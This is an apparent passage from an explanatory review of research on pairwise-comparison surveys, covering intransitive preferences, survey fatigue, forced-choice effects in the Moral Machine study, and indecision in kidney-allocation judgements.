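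The two sets of results may differ because the studies used different pairs. Boerstler's team deliberately included some in which one patient was clearly better. Clayton's team also found that it could change people's consistency with highly artificial profiles, but not with realistic ones. The Clayton team's correction is meant for averages over many randomly generated profiles, where using a single value of t causes less error than it would for one lopsided pair.

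The deepest assumption is that a true preference exists. In an appendix, Clayton and colleagues consider people whose valuations fluctuate and who always choose what they value more at that moment. These people make no mistakes, so an observed 60% needs no correction. Many economists interpret the random errors in standard choice models this way. Clayton and colleagues reject this account for most conjoint surveys, partly because experiments show people violating expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Those experiments are weak evidence against the account, since people with fluctuating valuations can also violate that theory. The kidney results also favour fluctuation over a constant rate of mistakes, because people wavered more when their scores for the two patients were close.

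The appendix also covers an intermediate case called probability matching, in which someone who leans towards A with a strength of 60% chooses A 60% of the time instead of always. Clayton and colleagues show that their correction still works here for estimating how many people lean towards A on balance. So 60% and 64% can both be correct. The lower figure predicts how many people would choose A on a given day, which is what counts in an election. The higher figure estimates how many favour A overall, which seems more relevant to a lasting policy.

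### Do preferences go round in circles?

Repeating a pair doesn't test whether answers to different pairs are consistent with each other. Standard choice models require transitivity, but a sensible-looking rule can violate it. An example is giving a kidney to whichever patient has waited longer if the waiting times differ by more than a year, and otherwise to whoever would gain more years of life.

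| Patient | Years waited | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 30 |
| Y | 3 | 20 |
| Z | 4 | 10 |

This person chooses X over Y and Y over Z, because the waiting times in each pair are close and the chosen patient would gain more years. But Z has waited two years longer than X, so the person chooses Z over X.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for people whose choices form a cycle. He made up five gambles, from a (a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00) to e (an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00). Each step from a to e lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. Students saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some students to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing a with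 e.

Tversky tested 18 Harvard students, picked the 8 who showed signs of this pattern, and had them judge every pair 20 times over five weeks. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight produced cycles of this kind, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. One student described following almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. After Tversky explained transitivity, the students were nearly certain that their choices had been transitive.

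Because Tversky selected the students, his experiment cannot show how common cycles are. He only wanted to know whether people could produce them reliably. Whether he showed even that is disputed, because his test counts a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that this criterion can indicate cycles in people who are always consistent.

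In their example, a professor meets a student at the alumni center (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C), and picks whichever is closer to where she is teaching that day. Her order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her preferences would count as cyclical by Tversky's criterion, although she has a consistent ranking every day.

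Regenwetter and colleagues propose a different test, called the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

A consistent ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If A beats B on 90% of occasions and B beats C on 90%, both must hold on at least 80% of occasions, so consistent rankings require A to beat C at least 80% of the time. In general, the sum of the first two rates minus the third cannot exceed 1. If A beats C only 70% of the time, the result is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of consistent rankings can explain the choices. They still meet Tversky's criterion, because A wins most of the time against both B and C. The professor's choices give ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1, so she passes this test.

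The student quoted above chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%. The sum, 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, is over the limit. But each percentage comes from only 20 choices, so the sum has a standard error of about 0.17, and these figures could easily come from someone whose true sum is within the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data along with data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found violations only about as often as chance would produce them. They attribute most apparent cycles to people moving between consistent rankings.

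However, passing the test does not prove that someone is consistent. A person who followed one cycle half the time and the opposite cycle the other half would choose each option in 50% of comparisons and pass easily. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) points out that the approach also assumes people draw a new ranking at random for every choice. The professor instead keeps the same ranking all day.

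Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have not settled the dispute. *Risky decision making* reports that several teams failed to reproduce his pattern, and that a mixture of transitive preferences could have produced his original data. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals violated Tversky's criterion in predictable ways, but the professor's example shows that such violations do not prove a cycle. Economists have since used response times as additional evidence of which option people prefer, and report cycles that random error around transitive preferences cannot explain. Real cycles probably exist, but they seem to cause much less inconsistency than ordinary wavering.

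People who switch between rankings are a problem for survey researchers even if each ranking is transitive. If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time, no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the answers. Yet they pass the triangle inequality, which any mix of transitive rankings must satisfy (0.73 + 0.73 − 0.60 = 0.86, below the limit of 1). A poor fit may therefore mean only that the person sometimes prioritizes one consideration and sometimes another.

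### How a group can cycle when no member does

The professor's three rankings could also belong to three different people:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three voters are choosing among options A, B and C. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every option then loses to another by two votes to one, although each voter's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

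If the group votes on two options at a time, the order of the votes determines the outcome, so whoever sets the order can make any option win. If the group votes on A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it votes on B against C first, B wins and then loses to A.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split in every pair, although the actual split is two to one. Collecting more answers from similar voters would not correct this error. A reader could mistake the equal scores for indifference, even though every voter prefers some options to others.

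Many surveys ask each person about only a few pairs and then pool the answers. If the pooled answers form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, researchers can't tell whether individuals are contradicting themselves or disagreeing with each other. Finding out requires asking the same people about all three pairs, preferably more than once. The distinction matters because someone who contradicts themselves might want to reconsider, whereas a group that disagrees needs a fair way to decide. One person's choices can also form a cycle by majority rule, as a group's can, for instance if they always choose the patient who is better on two out of three conflicting considerations.

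### Experts who contradict themselves on magnitudes

Questions about how much better one option is than another can expose another kind of inconsistency. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) asked six researchers connected with effective altruism to compare 15 pieces of research, from a comment on an internet forum to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its decisions rely on estimates of how much more valuable one project is than another. For each pair, the researchers stated how many times as valuable one work was as the other.

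The software chose the pairs by sorting, which rules out cycles, but the sizes of the answers could still conflict. One researcher rated work M at 2 times the value of L, L at 100 times K, and K at 2 times J. These ratios imply that M is worth 400 times as much as J, but the researcher answered 33 when comparing the two directly. Another researcher, who tried hard to be consistent and mostly succeeded, still gave one direct ratio of 10 where the chain of comparisons implied 50,000.

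The six researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one work was than another. For one researcher, the most valuable work was worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable. For another, the ratio was in the trillions. These answers would be of some use to a funder who only needed to know which work was better, but not to one who wanted to divide a budget in proportion to value.

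Some of the inconsistency came from the task itself. The researchers spent only an hour or two on it, and some were unsure what "value" meant, for instance whether to subtract what would have happened without the work. One said afterwards that he had very little intuition about a piece of research's impact unless he had thought about it deeply. Sempere's software combines conflicting answers by taking their geometric mean, which turns 400 and 33 into about 115. If the researcher had no settled view of the ratio, that figure is no more trustworthy than either original answer.

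In a follow-up experiment, described in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), researchers estimated the value of nine grants in two ways. They compared grants in pairs, and they also compared each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of a well-known researcher's work. This time they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. In many cases, a researcher's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. The researchers may have been overconfident with both methods, since Sempere considered most of the ranges too narrow.

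The researchers then discussed the grants for an hour and made new estimates, whose ranges mostly overlapped. Some of the overlap was due to wide ranges. One researcher's range for one grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000, on a scale where all the grants together were worth about 100, so it would have overlapped with almost any other estimate. The discussion may have given everyone the same relevant facts, but it may also have led people to defer to the most confident speaker. Sempere treats the agreement as a weak sign of accuracy and suggests checking it against estimates from a separate group that has not heard the discussion.

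## Do people tire of answering, and does it spoil the data?

Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether people who gradually considered fewer features of kidney patients were saving effort or had worked out what mattered to them. The same doubt applies to any long survey. A choice model needs many answers per person, and the later ones may be less reliable.

### Four problems called fatigue

People use the word "fatigue" for four different problems. Boredom sets in over a long survey, even if each question is easy. Overload happens when a single question contains more information than a person can weigh, so it can occur on the first screen. Dropout doesn't make the remaining answers worse, but it changes who is in the sample. Boerstler's team analysed only people who had given at least 300 answers, and such people may be unusually patient. Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions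 wears people down in general, so that a judge or a doctor decides worse as the day goes on. Shortening a survey may reduce boredom and dropout, but it doesn't reduce the overload from a single question.

The usual account of boredom and overload comes from the psychologist Jon Krosnick. To answer a question well, a person has to understand it, search their memory for relevant considerations, combine these into a judgement and fit that judgement to one of the permitted answers. Krosnick borrowed the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" for giving an answer that is just good enough to move on. People who satisfice mildly go through all four steps carelessly, while those who do it severely skip the search and the judgement and pick an answer that looks reasonable. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the task is hard, when the respondent finds such tasks difficult and when motivation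 is low.

Researchers can't directly observe whether respondents are thinking carefully, so they look for signs that they aren't. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the breaking point*, mention rushing, skipping instructions and choosing an answer because of its position. Other signs are giving the same answer to a whole block of questions and, in choice surveys, attending to only one or two features. Careful respondents can show each of these signs too. A fast respondent may be practised, and someone who ignores a kidney patient's weight may consider it irrelevant.

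### Thirty comparisons in a row

In 2015, the same team ran six surveys to find out how many pairwise comparisons people can make before their answers get worse. They asked 6,534 people to choose between two imaginary candidates for US president, thirty times in a row. Respondents saw between 4 and 20 facts about each candidate, ranging from position on abortion to favourite sport. These always included education and party, which the team varied at random.

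If people stop paying attention, a candidate's party should make less difference to their choices. The table gives the effects for the 4,921 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. An effect of 0.186 means the more popular level of education raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 18.6 percentage points.

| Comparison | Effect of education | Effect of party | Variation in choices explained by both |
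|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.186 | 0.263 | 10.4% |
| 2nd | 0.152 | 0.238 | 7.9% |
| 30th | 0.140 | 0.233 | 7.5% |

Most of the decline came after a single comparison, which is too early for boredom. One possible reason is that the survey's opening questions about people's own education and party made those two facts stand out at first. The effects barely changed between the second comparison and the thirtieth. Each has a standard error of about 0.01, so chance could explain the remaining difference.

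Even if carelessness caused all of that difference, it would have risen only slightly. Under the correction by Clayton's team, random mistakes multiply every effect by 1 − 2t, where t is the share of answers that people swap by mistake. If people swapped 15% of their answers in the second comparison, the smaller effects in the thirtieth imply that they swapped about 16% to 18% in that one.

Steady effects do not prove that people kept reading everything. If bored respondents looked only at the party, the party effect would stay steady or even grow. But the effects of other features, such as age, military service and policy positions, also held up when the team checked them. The averages cannot show whether some people became careless while others improved.

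The respondents were also well suited to the task. Mechanical Turk draws on a small pool of people who take many surveys for money, in this case $1.25, and hardly anyone dropped out, which is typical there. The 1,613 people in the sixth survey, who gave similar results, came from another panel of people who had signed up for online surveys. Most Americans also know what they think about Republicans and Democrats. The researchers warn that fatigue may set in sooner among people with little experience of surveys, or on subjects such as the details of a complex policy. Allocating kidneys is less familiar than choosing a president, and the participants in Boerstler's study made twice as many comparisons per session.

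### When one question contains too much

The number of facts in each question also matters, because leaving facts out can distort the answers. Suppose a kidney survey gives the patients' ages but not the years of life they would gain. Respondents may favour the younger patient because they assume that a younger person will gain more years. The weight they appear to give age then partly reflects the value they place on years gained. Bansak and colleagues call this masking. Adding the missing fact removes it, but also gives people more to read and more reason to satisfice.

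This makes overload hard to measure. If party matters less in a longer table, people may be overloaded, or they may no longer need party as a clue to a candidate's policies. Bansak and colleagues therefore lengthened their tables with facts that revealed nothing about the features they were studying. To find such facts, they showed people four core features of a US Senate candidate and asked them to guess other facts, such as which nineteenth-century president the candidate was related to. They kept a fact as filler only if no core feature shifted the guesses by more than 7 percentage points. They did the same for hotel rooms.

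New respondents then made choices with different amounts of filler. The core features explained their choices less well as the filler increased, but the decline was modest even with 35 filler facts. This is encouraging for researchers who want longer tables, but respondents can easily skip filler about presidential relatives. Twenty relevant facts that point in different directions could be much harder to handle.

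An experiment at Duke University in 2019 used eye-trackers to record what 122 students and local residents looked at as they made 120 choices between imaginary presidential candidates, with a break in the middle. The candidates were shown in tables that ranged from two candidates with five features each (10 cells) to three candidates with eleven (33 cells). People looked at more cells in the largest tables than in the smallest, about 15 instead of 7, but at a smaller share of them, about 45% instead of 71%.

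Their choices nevertheless depended on much the same features. Strong support for gun control, as opposed to strong opposition, raised a candidate's chances by 52 points in the smallest tables and 46 in the largest. For taxes on the wealthy, the figures were 41 and 46. People also tended to look most at the features that most influenced their choices, although the typical correlation for an individual was only 0.32. The researchers conclude that people cope with a crowded table by concentrating on what matters to them. The effect of party fell from 16 points to 10, but this could be due to masking rather than overload, since the largest tables always included the candidates' policies.

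These results support using fairly detailed questions, but they make small weights harder to interpret. If the estimated weight on waiting time is close to zero, respondents may have considered it and found it unimportant, or they may never have read that row. Eye-tracking can't fully separate the two, because where people look can affect what they care about as well as reflect it.

### Getting careless or changing one's values

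Economists and transport researchers have studied fatigue in choice experiments for longer, with a method that tries to separate noisier answers from different values. They multiply the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number called the scale, λ:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−λ(s_A − s_B)).

A low λ means the random errors are large compared with the differences in score. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, people choose A 73% of the time when λ is 1, but 62% when λ is 0.5.

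Carelessness lowers λ, which shrinks all the estimated weights by the same proportion and leaves the trade-offs between features unchanged. A change in values alters the trade-offs. The invented weights from the kidney example illustrate the difference:

| Answers | Weight per year of life | Weight per year waited | One year of waiting counts as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the survey | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.5 years of life |
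| Late, if people only become careless | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.5 years of life |
| Late, if waiting comes to matter less | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.25 years of life |

The method has two limitations. Choices reveal only the scale multiplied by the weights, so if people came to care half as much about everything, the change would appear in the model as more noise. Satisficing can also look like a change in values, because someone too bored to read the waiting times will produce results similar to the last row of the table.

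For years, researchers who wanted short surveys cited a 1994 paper by Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly, in which the scale fell as people worked through up to sixteen choices. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) re-examined the question in *Not bored yet*, using five travel surveys from four countries, each with 8 to 16 choices per person. All five surveys presented the choices in random order. Otherwise, a survey that happened to put its hardest questions last would seem to tire people out.

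None of the surveys showed a steady fall in scale, and several showed a rise. In one group of Atlanta drivers, the scale was 23% higher at the eighth question than at the first, which suggests that people were learning how to answer. Allowing the scale to vary made almost no difference to the results that planners use, such as how much people would pay to save an hour of travel.

Bradley and Daly's survey may have been unusually tedious. It gave each person nine options and kept pairing them until it could work out a complete ranking, so people may have seen the same options repeatedly. Hess and colleagues suggest this repetition as one reason for the different result. If they are right, the warning applies to surveys that rank items by sorting, which need fewer questions because they reuse familiar options.

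A high scale can be misleading, as one of the Danish samples shows. Among 1,725 people who were not commuting, the scale at the second question was only about a third of its value at the first. The drop came from a problem with the first question, not from worse answers at the second. So many people chose the option on the left in the first question that travel time had no detectable effect on their answers. The estimated scale was high because that pattern is easy to predict.

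Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, did find a decline when they asked people to make repeated choices about high-speed internet service. The quality of the online answers fell, while people who answered by mail stayed consistent throughout. People with a paper form may find it easier to take a break, but the mail and online respondents were separate samples and may have differed in other ways.

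### How learning and tiring can hide each other

Practice should make answers more consistent and boredom should make them less so, so a flat average can hide both effects. If people choose the option they prefer 70% of the time at the start of a survey, 80% in the middle and 70% at the end, a researcher who compares only the start with the end will see no change. Several earlier studies that Hess and colleagues review found a rise followed by a fall, with the turning point after six questions in one study and nine in another. The two effects can also cancel out between people. If half the sample improves from 70% to 80% while the other half declines from 80% to 70%, the average can stay at 75% throughout.

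Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) looked for such groups in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*. In Ireland, 624 people made sixteen choices about protecting five rare kinds of fish in Lough Melvin, a lake on the border with Northern Ireland. Each time, they could choose doing nothing or one of two conservation schemes, which would save different fish at different costs in tax. In a model that assumed everyone changed in the same way, answers became slightly noisier towards the end. The team then used a model that sorted people into seven groups by whether their values or the noise in their answers (the error variance) differed in the first eight choices, the last four, or both, compared with the four in between.

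The model put about 66% of people in the group whose values and error variance stayed the same throughout. Another 17% changed in their values and 17% in their error variance. About six in ten of those who changed differed from the middle stage in both the early and late stages, so learning and fatigue may indeed mask each other's effects.

But in this model, "learning" is only a label for any early difference, and "fatigue" for any late one. Among the people whose error variance changed, the early answers were much less random than those in the middle, the opposite of what learning should produce. The team also divided the sixteen choices into stages by picking the division that fitted best, which makes it easier to find differences between the stages.

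The most plausible case of fatigue is the roughly 12% of respondents whose values differed at the end. By then, the number of fish saved had no detectable effect on their choices. It seems more likely that they had stopped reading that part of the question than that they had stopped caring about fish within a few minutes.

Unlike in the travel surveys, how researchers treated these changes affected the main result. The typical amount people would pay to save one kind of fish was about €25 in most of the simpler models and about €40 in the model with seven groups. Some of that gap may come from the larger model's greater flexibility rather than from fatigue.

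Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, offer a test that doesn't require researchers to guess the groups in advance. Standard conjoint analysis assumes that people would answer a question the same way wherever it came in the survey. Their method uses a machine-learning program to search for any pattern that contradicts this assumption, and relies only on the researcher having randomised the features. In principle, it can detect changes that cancel out in an average. It shows whether answers depend on position, but not whether people learned, tired or changed their minds.

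### Do tired professionals make worse decisions?

Some researchers claim more broadly that making decisions drains people over a working day. The best-known evidence comes from a study of judges, who were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or just after a food break. Critics replied that the study probably overestimated the effect. If cases are not heard in random order, a pattern over the day may reflect which cases are heard at what time.

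*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) found 82 publications. Researchers found a significant effect in 45% of their quantitative tests for decision fatigue. That is far more than chance would produce, but the review also reports that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly. With such a loose definition, almost any trend over the day could count as evidence, since researchers have attributed both more antibiotic prescriptions and fewer recommendations for surgery to decision fatigue.

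A stricter test fixes the prediction before anyone sees the data. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues ran such a test in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025), using 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care, on a five-level scale. They predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, to be safe, and would more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint.

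The main comparison used 9,648 afternoon calls, taken while the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. Morning-shift nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had worked for about half an hour and handled 4. Both groups took calls from the same queue in practically random order, yet their ratings were almost the same. A second comparison, of calls just before and just after breaks, showed slight differences, but they were the opposite of what we would expect if fatigue affected ratings.

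The same data could easily have led to a false finding of fatigue. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight, but different people call at night, when other clinics have closed.

Andersson and colleagues calculate that in every test the data were over 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. This overstates the evidence, because the result depends on how large an effect the researchers considered possible. They allowed for effects of ten points on a scale that runs from 0 to 4, and with a range that wide, the calculation can favour no effect even when there is a small one. In the afternoon comparison, the tired nurses' ratings were 0.07 points higher, with a standard error of 0.04. If the researchers had expected effects of around 0.2 points, the same result would not have clearly favoured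 either hypothesis.

The plausible effects range from about zero to 0.15 points, so the study rules out a large effect on urgency ratings but not a very small one. The nurses had software to guide their questions, which may have prevented lapses, and nobody measured how tired they felt.

*Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2026) examined the pressure of the moment, as distinct from tiredness, among emergency doctors in San Francisco. It estimated how demanding each doctor's other patients had been over the past 90 minutes, using only what the hospital knew before treatment began. Patients arrived and reached particular doctors more or less at random, so the study could compare the same doctor treating similar patients under light and heavy loads.

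Doctors ordered 19% more of the common tests and 16% fewer of the rare, more targeted ones during the busiest fifth of the time than during the quietest fifth. A patient's chance of being admitted to hospital was 28% higher when the doctor's load was in the top tenth than in the bottom tenth. The extra patients admitted were healthier than those usually admitted, which suggests that overloaded doctors were being cautious.

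This is consistent with the Swedish result. The nurses dealt with one caller at a time, and the comparison was based on how much work they had already done. The doctors were handling several patients at once, and the analysis separated their current load from their load earlier in the shift. Experts' decisions changed when they had too much to think about at once, but hours of earlier work had little visible effect.

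### Which claims about fatigue survive?

Practised respondents can make thirty comparisons on a familiar subject with little loss of quality on average. The evidence does not support a general rule that people's answers get worse after ten or fifteen questions. There is also no good evidence that every kind of decision gets worse as the day goes on.

The case for overload is stronger. People leave much of a crowded question unread, which matters most when a researcher wants to know how much they value the less prominent features. There is also reasonable evidence that a minority of respondents change how they answer during a survey, although researchers often can't tell why.

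Much less is known about fatigue in long surveys on unfamiliar moral questions, or among workers who spend hours comparing chatbot answers and may have to read two long texts for each comparison. Researchers can easily check their own data for fatigue by randomising the question order and repeating a few questions at the start, middle and end. Asking some respondents which facts they ignored, and why, would help show whether they considered a feature unimportant or never read about it.

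## What is lost when people must pick one of two options?

Many of the surveys described so far used forced choices. The Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, used them on a much larger scale. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed visitors a car that could not avoid an accident. The car could stay on course or swerve, and either way people or animals would die. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred in each of 13 accidents per session.

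The accidents differed in nine factors, including the number of victims and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The team used 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories to estimate how much each factor mattered, as in a conjoint experiment. People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. They also favoured women over men and executives over homeless people, but less strongly.

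In 2017, a German ethics commission said that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned of a strong backlash when a car that gives children no priority kills some of them, but they did not conclude that governments must follow public opinion instead.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the format had produced much of this apparent preference for inequality. A visitor who thought cars should ignore gender had no way to say so. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how manufacturers should program cars, with one question for each of eight factors. They randomly assigned some people to choose between two answers, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The rest could also choose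 to treat the lives of both groups equally.

When people had to pick one of two answers, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was offered as a third answer, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every factor except the number of people, and about 80% chose it for children and the elderly.

If the people who wanted equal treatment had picked at random when forced to choose, the two-answer version would have split nearly evenly on gender. Most of them must have leaned towards women. The question mentioned no other difference between the groups, so even a slight leaning could decide the answer. The 87.7% is therefore a fair measure of which way people lean, but it is almost no evidence of how much gender matters to them or whether they want a car to act on it.

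In a reply in the same issue of *Nature*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that "kill" appeared in the first two answers but not in the third, which could just as accurately have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 people, where the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature being asked about. Large majorities still chose that answer for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. For half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. The wording affected the answers, but not enough to explain the result for gender.

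The reply also included unpublished data. After their 13 decisions, Moral Machine users could open a page with a slider for each factor and leave a slider in the middle to express equal concern. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for gender and fitness, for which the game had shown only weak preferences. It was also the most common for social status, although the same users' decisions had favoured people of high status. For age, most users still leaned towards the young.

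Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own decisions rather than in the middle, so it may have anchored people to their forced answers. But someone who leans only slightly towards children can move a slider a little, whereas Bigman and Gray's three answers offered nothing between full priority and full equality. With both methods, people did not want cars to consider gender or status, but it is still unclear how many want cars to consider age.

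### Reasons for not choosing

People who want equal treatment have a settled view, but the question doesn't offer it as an answer. Others have no settled answer, and the simplest reason is indifference, when nothing that matters to them favours either side. For example, they may be indifferent between two kidney patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four.

Someone can also be torn between strong reasons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, quote a person whom Keswani's team had interviewed about two kidney patients. One would live 10 more years and had a dependent, and the other would live 20 more years and had none. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the person said. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of 20 interviewees, who each talked through three comparisons. Eight showed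 such signs in at least two. Hedging and self-correction counted as signs, so the 18 probably include some people who were just thinking aloud.

A person who is torn may believe that one option is better and that more thought would reveal which. Some philosophers argue that there is sometimes no such ranking to find. Their best-known argument, the small-improvement argument, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* with an example from Joseph Raz about two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist:

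1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, say with a higher salary, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. Therefore the two original careers are not equally good either, because anything better than one of two equals would also be better than the other.

Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, concludes that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this relation parity. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. We can imagine a chain of sculptors from the bad one up to Michelangelo, each a little better than the last. Chang thinks that if Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the chain, the small step to the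 next cannot make them incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

The main objection is that "better than" is vague. Perhaps one career is better or the two are equal, but it is indeterminate which, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. The first and third premises would then be neither true nor false. Chang replies that the hardest comparisons are not borderline cases of a vague word. Other critics say that one career may be better even if we can't tell.

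A survey researcher can use the argument without settling this dispute, because a small improvement separates indifference from the other states. If someone is indifferent between patients A and B and values an extra year of life, giving either patient that year should settle the choice. Allowing a margin of doubt around the scores changes little. Suppose a person is undecided whenever two scores are less than 1 apart, but prefers an improved A to A and an improved B to B. Each improvement must then add at least 1 to the patient's score. Improved A's score minus B's, plus improved B's score minus A's, is therefore at least 2, so one of these differences must be at least 1, and that improvement settles the choice. If neither improvement settles it, no single score per patient can describe this person's preferences, even with the margin.

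When a protected value is at stake, even a large improvement in an option may not change a person's choice. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, use the term for values that people refuse to trade for others, especially for money. They propose that such values come from rules about actions rather than concern about outcomes. For example, someone who thinks it wrong to sell a place on the kidney waiting list may reject any price, whatever the hospital could do with the money. People with protected values may also pay little attention to quantities, get angry at the question or deny that any trade-off is needed.

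As Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues point out, a person who refuses every exchange acts as if the protected thing had infinite utility, and it is not clear that this idea is coherent. If a respondent never accepts an exchange, the weight that best fits their answers grows without limit. But when Baron and Leshner challenged people who expressed protected values, many of these values gave way. A refusal on a survey may therefore express either a strict rule or a strong feeling that the respondent has not tested against a hard case.

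### What people mean by tossing a coin

In *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 60 people judged 15 pairs of kidney patients and had to pick one patient from each pair. Another 62 judged the same pairs but could decline to choose by answering "flip a coin".

| Group | Answers for the more popular patient | Answers for the other patient | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
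| Could toss a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

Leaving out the coin toss made a difference, because the people who wanted it did not simply choose at random when forced to pick a patient. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin tosses went to the more popular patient when people had to choose. Splitting the tosses evenly between the patients gives the more popular ones 77%, which is lower than their share when people had to choose, and discarding the tosses gives 89%, which is higher. So these people had a leaning, but they did not want it to decide who got the kidney.

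For one pair of patients, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. Among the 62 people who could also toss a coin, only 22 picked that patient and 35 tossed the coin. McElfresh and colleagues describe the same pattern for two patients who differ by one drink a week. Nearly everyone favours the lighter drinker if they must choose, but most would rather toss a coin. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced answers would give that one drink a large weight, and so would strongly favour lighter drinkers over heavier ones.

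The team then built five models of when people toss a coin. These work like standard choice models, except that the coin has a score too. In the simplest model, A's score is the difference in value between the patients, d, B's score is −d, and the coin's score is a fixed number λ. The probability of a coin toss is then

P(coin) = e^λ / (e^d + e^−d + e^λ).

With λ = 1, a person tosses the coin 55% of the time when d is 0.5 and 27% of the time when d is 2. The other models use different scores to represent other reasons for indecision. To compare the models, the team gave 132 new people 40 random pairs each, again letting them toss a coin. They left out the 26 people who never tossed the coin. For each remaining person, they fitted every model to half of the answers and tested it on the other half.

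| When the model predicts a coin toss | People whose answers it predicted best (of 106) |
|---|---|
| The patients are about equally deserving | 29 |
| Both patients are very deserving | 22 |
| One patient is much more deserving | 11 |
| Neither patient is deserving enough | 8 |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network, whose predictions come without an explanation, was the most accurate for another 30 people. A standard choice model was the most accurate for only five, and random guessing for one. The team concludes that different people toss coins for different reasons, and that the options being nearly equal is only one of them.

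The broad conclusion is better supported than the individual counts, because the models made similar predictions. The model based on two very deserving patients typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 44%, compared with 41% for the standard model and 33% for guessing among three answers. Each model was fitted to 20 answers per person, so chance could easily decide which came first. The last row of the table is also weak evidence against conflict between reasons, since the model in that row judges each patient only by the feature on which they compare worst.

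Choosing the coin toss is itself ambiguous. Some people may choose it because they cannot decide, and others because they have decided that a lottery is fair. McElfresh's team accepts both explanations and adds that some people may want to avoid responsibility for a hard decision.

### Priorities that no single case reveals

Giving people more answer options does not help if they are asked to judge the wrong thing. People comparing two patients judge one case, but the researcher wants a rule that will decide all cases. Flanigan and Si show that the answers may not contain the information needed to find the rule a person wants.

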